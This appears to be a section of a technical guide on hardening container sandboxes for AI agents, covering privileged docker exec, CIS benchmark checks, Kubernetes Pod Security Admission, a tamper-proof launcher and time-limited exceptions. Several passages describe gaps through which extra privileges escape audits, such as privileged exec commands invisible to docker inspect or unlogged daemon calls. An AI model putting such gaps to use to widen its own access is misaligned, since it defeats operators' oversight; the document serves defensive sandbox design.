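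#### Commands started in a running container

The `docker exec` command runs an additional command in a running container. According to Docker's reference page, its `--privileged` option gives extended privileges to that command. The container's settings and the capability masks of its other processes don't change, so `docker inspect` still shows the container as not privileged. To detect the added privileges, a reviewer has to check the mask of the new command's process while it is running.

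Some agent programs start a container once and then send every command into it through `docker exec`. If a developer adds `--privileged` to that call, each of the agent's commands runs with extra capabilities, even though the container passes its audit. The `--user` option also needs checking, because it can run a command as root in a container that the operator set up for an ordinary user. The command then gets the container's capabilities, which is another reason to drop them all.

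The CIS Docker Benchmark tells operators not to use privileged `docker exec` commands. According to Tenable's copy of this check, if a container needs more capabilities, the operator should name each one at launch. This makes the privileges visible in the configuration, but gives them to everything in the container for as long as it runs. For an agent, it is usually better to run the privileged program in a separate container.

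Finding privileged `docker exec` commands after they have run depends on the host's logs. Under a US military configuration rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), administrators search the host's audit log for `docker exec` commands with the `--privileged` or `--user` option. The rule's suggested search returns only entries that contain both option names, so it can miss a privileged command that doesn't specify a user. A program that contacts the Docker daemon directly may leave no `docker exec` entry in the log.

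### Automatic checks

#### The CIS Docker Benchmark

The benchmark covers many of the settings in the review. Wazuh, which makes security-monitoring software, lists version 1.7.0's checks for an AppArmor profile, SELinux options, restricted capabilities and privileged containers. Tenable lists *5.32 Ensure that the Docker socket is not mounted inside any containers*.

Most of these checks have a yes-or-no answer, so they are easy to automate. Capabilities are the exception, because a program can report that a container has SYS_PTRACE, but a person has to decide whether the agent's work requires it. An agent container with NET_ADMIN, a custom seccomp profile and a writable home directory might pass most of the checks and still be a poor sandbox.

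The benchmark also lags behind Docker. CIS (2025) released version 1.8.0 for Docker 28 in July 2025, with changes to 27 recommendations, and its download page still listed that version a year later. Docker had reached version 29.10.1 by November 2026. The older checks remain useful, but they cannot cover options or defaults that Docker introduced after the benchmark's release.

Docker publishes a free script, Docker Bench for Security, that runs dozens of the checks. As of April 2024 it followed version 1.6.0 of the benchmark. An operator can run it as a container, but Platform9's *docker bench security script* warns that this container needs elevated privileges because it uses the host's files, process-ID namespace and network namespace. Platform9's example also mounts the Docker socket. Running the script directly on the host avoids creating another container with that much access. The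 agent should never be able to start or change the script.

#### Configuration tests

Vendors also package the checks as tests that a team can run whenever a configuration changes. For example, a single command runs Powerpipe's *Ensure that docker exec commands are not used with the privileged option*.

A team's own test can be stricter than the benchmark because the team knows what its agent needs. The test should compare the combined Compose or development-container settings with a list of permitted ones. A list of forbidden settings is easier to start with but goes out of date whenever Docker adds an option. For example, a list written before Docker introduced `--use-api-socket` would not include it.

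Reading the files isn't enough, for the reasons given above. A second test should start the container on the kind of host that will run it and check a few results:

- The bounding set has exactly the expected mask.
- The seccomp value is 2, and the process has the expected AppArmor or SELinux label.
- The mounts, devices and namespaces match a saved list.
- A command that should fail, such as mounting temporary storage, does fail.

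A container will sometimes differ from the saved list for harmless reasons. Docker 29.5.0, for instance, began giving each container its own time namespace where the kernel supports it. Someone should review each difference before updating the list, because the test is no longer useful if people accept every difference out of habit.

Tests like these find a bad configuration before a team adopts it, but they do not stop anyone from later starting a different container by hand. Preventing that requires a rule enforced when containers start.

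### Rules that block a container

#### Kubernetes admission

Kubernetes can check each pod before creating it. The built-in checker, Pod Security Admission, compares the pod with one of the standard levels described earlier, such as Baseline or Restricted. Operators choose the level by labelling a Kubernetes namespace, which is a named group of pods and other resources, unrelated to the kernel's namespaces.

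Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* defines three modes, and a namespace can use a different level for each:

| Mode | What happens to a pod that breaks the rules |
|---|---|
| Enforce | Kubernetes rejects it |
| Audit | Kubernetes creates it and adds a note to the audit log |
| Warn | Kubernetes creates it and shows the user a warning |

Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* gives an example that enforces Baseline and uses Restricted for warnings and audit notes. This is a practical starting point for existing agents because the warnings show which would fail under Restricted. The operator can test a change beforehand with `--dry-run`.

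When an operator turns on enforcement, Kubernetes checks the pods already running against the new level and returns any violations as warnings, but it does not remove the pods. A privileged agent can keep running in a namespace labelled Restricted until something stops it, and then Kubernetes refuses to create its replacement. An operator who ignores the warnings may discover the problem only during an outage.

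The example also fixes the rules to those of Kubernetes 1.36, because an upgrade could otherwise bring new rules that block working agents. The namespace then doesn't get later improvements to the rules until somebody changes the version, so updating it belongs in the upgrade routine.

The Baseline level does not allow NET_ADMIN, but moving an agent that needs only that capability to a namespace with the Privileged level would also allow `--privileged` containers and mounts of any host directory. Separate policy programs, such as Kyverno, can permit one capability for one kind of pod. With either method, the agent must not have Kubernetes credentials that let it edit the namespace labels or policies.

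#### A launcher the agent cannot alter

Docker on its own has no equivalent of these levels. It can send each request to an authorization plugin, which approves or refuses it. Operators who rely on such a plugin should run at least Docker version 29.3.1, which fixes a flaw that let some requests get past these plugins, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-34040*. For most agent sandboxes, it is simpler to let only one small program start containers.

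This launcher runs on the host and has access to the Docker daemon, which the agent lacks. It accepts a few values, such as a project name and an image from an approved list, and supplies every other option from its own settings. It should refuse any extra options. Its program file and settings must be outside every directory the agent can write to. The launcher should also log the complete configuration of each container it starts.

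Pasquini and colleagues similarly require that neither the model nor the container where it runs commands be able to change or bypass the policy that limits the agent. A change that the model suggests takes effect only if the user approves it. In the tools they tested, the orchestrating program enforced the policy, mostly by checking the arguments of the model's tool calls before running them. Code already running in the container does not pass through that check. When Docker withholds a capability, the kernel enforces the limit, so it applies to that code too.

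They also suggest running each tool that needs a capability in its own container, with only the capabilities it requires. The agent can call the tool through a narrow interface but cannot run its own code in that container. In their example, a port scanner, the agent can choose common scanning parameters, but the interface leaves out the feature that runs user-written scripts because it would let the agent run its own code. This takes more work than adding NET_RAW to the agent's container, and a mistake in the interface could still expose the privileged container. The approach suits a capability that the agent needs often and for a predictable purpose.

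### Exceptions with a reason, an owner and an expiry date

Some agents will need an option that the normal rules forbid. Each exception should list a reason, an owner and an expiry date, and the launcher or configuration test should reject the option if any of these is missing.

The reason should include the operation that fails without the option and the alternatives already tried. A later reviewer can retest "The browser's sandbox cannot create a user namespace" in a few minutes, but "Needed for tests" is too vague to verify.

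An exception's owner should be a person who understands the task and can remove the option, because when a team is listed as the owner, often nobody feels responsible. If the owner leaves, the exception needs a new owner. The agent can draft the request, but a person has to check its explanation and approve it.

The expiry date matters because an option may stay in place after the reason for it has gone. During the five days when the default filter blocked `socketcall`, Docker offered an alternative seccomp profile for containers with 32-bit programs and warned operators not to turn the filter off. An operator who forgot to remove that profile afterwards would have missed later improvements to the default profile, such as the block on obsolete socket types in version 29.10.0.

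A bug in the default AppArmor profile could have led to a similar leftover setting. On some hosts, including recent Ubuntu releases, the bug stopped processes in the same container from tracing or signalling each other. A team might have turned AppArmor off to get a debugger working, then left it off after version 29.10.1 fixed the bug, when this was no longer necessary.

An exception can also be limited to a specific component and period. STIG Viewer's *The Docker socket must not be mounted inside any containers* (2024) allows only a management component of Docker Enterprise to mount the socket, and only for its installation. An administrator who finds the socket still mounted after the installation therefore knows that the exception no longer applies.

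For the invented team above, suppose that the browser has to stay in the agent's container after all. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option | A custom seccomp profile that allows user namespaces |
| Applies to | The web-testing agent's container, and no other |
| Reason | The browser's sandbox cannot start with the default profile |
| Alternative tried | A separate browser container; the test program cannot control a browser over the network |
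| What it exposes | More of the host's kernel, to all code in the container |
| Owner | A named engineer on the web team |
| Expires | After 90 days, or at the next Docker update if that comes first |
| To renew | Rebuild the profile from Docker's current default and repeat the test |

A 90-day renewal period is arbitrary. A host-equivalent capability should have a much shorter period, perhaps the length of a single task, and a low-risk option could have a longer one. If the period is so short that owners renew without checking, a longer one with a real review is better.

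The launcher can refuse to start a container whose exception has expired, and warn the owner about a week before the expiry date. It can also attach the exception record's number to each container as an annotation. Since version 29.8.0, Docker can filter its list of containers by annotation, so a reviewer can find every container that uses a given exception and stop any still running after it expires.
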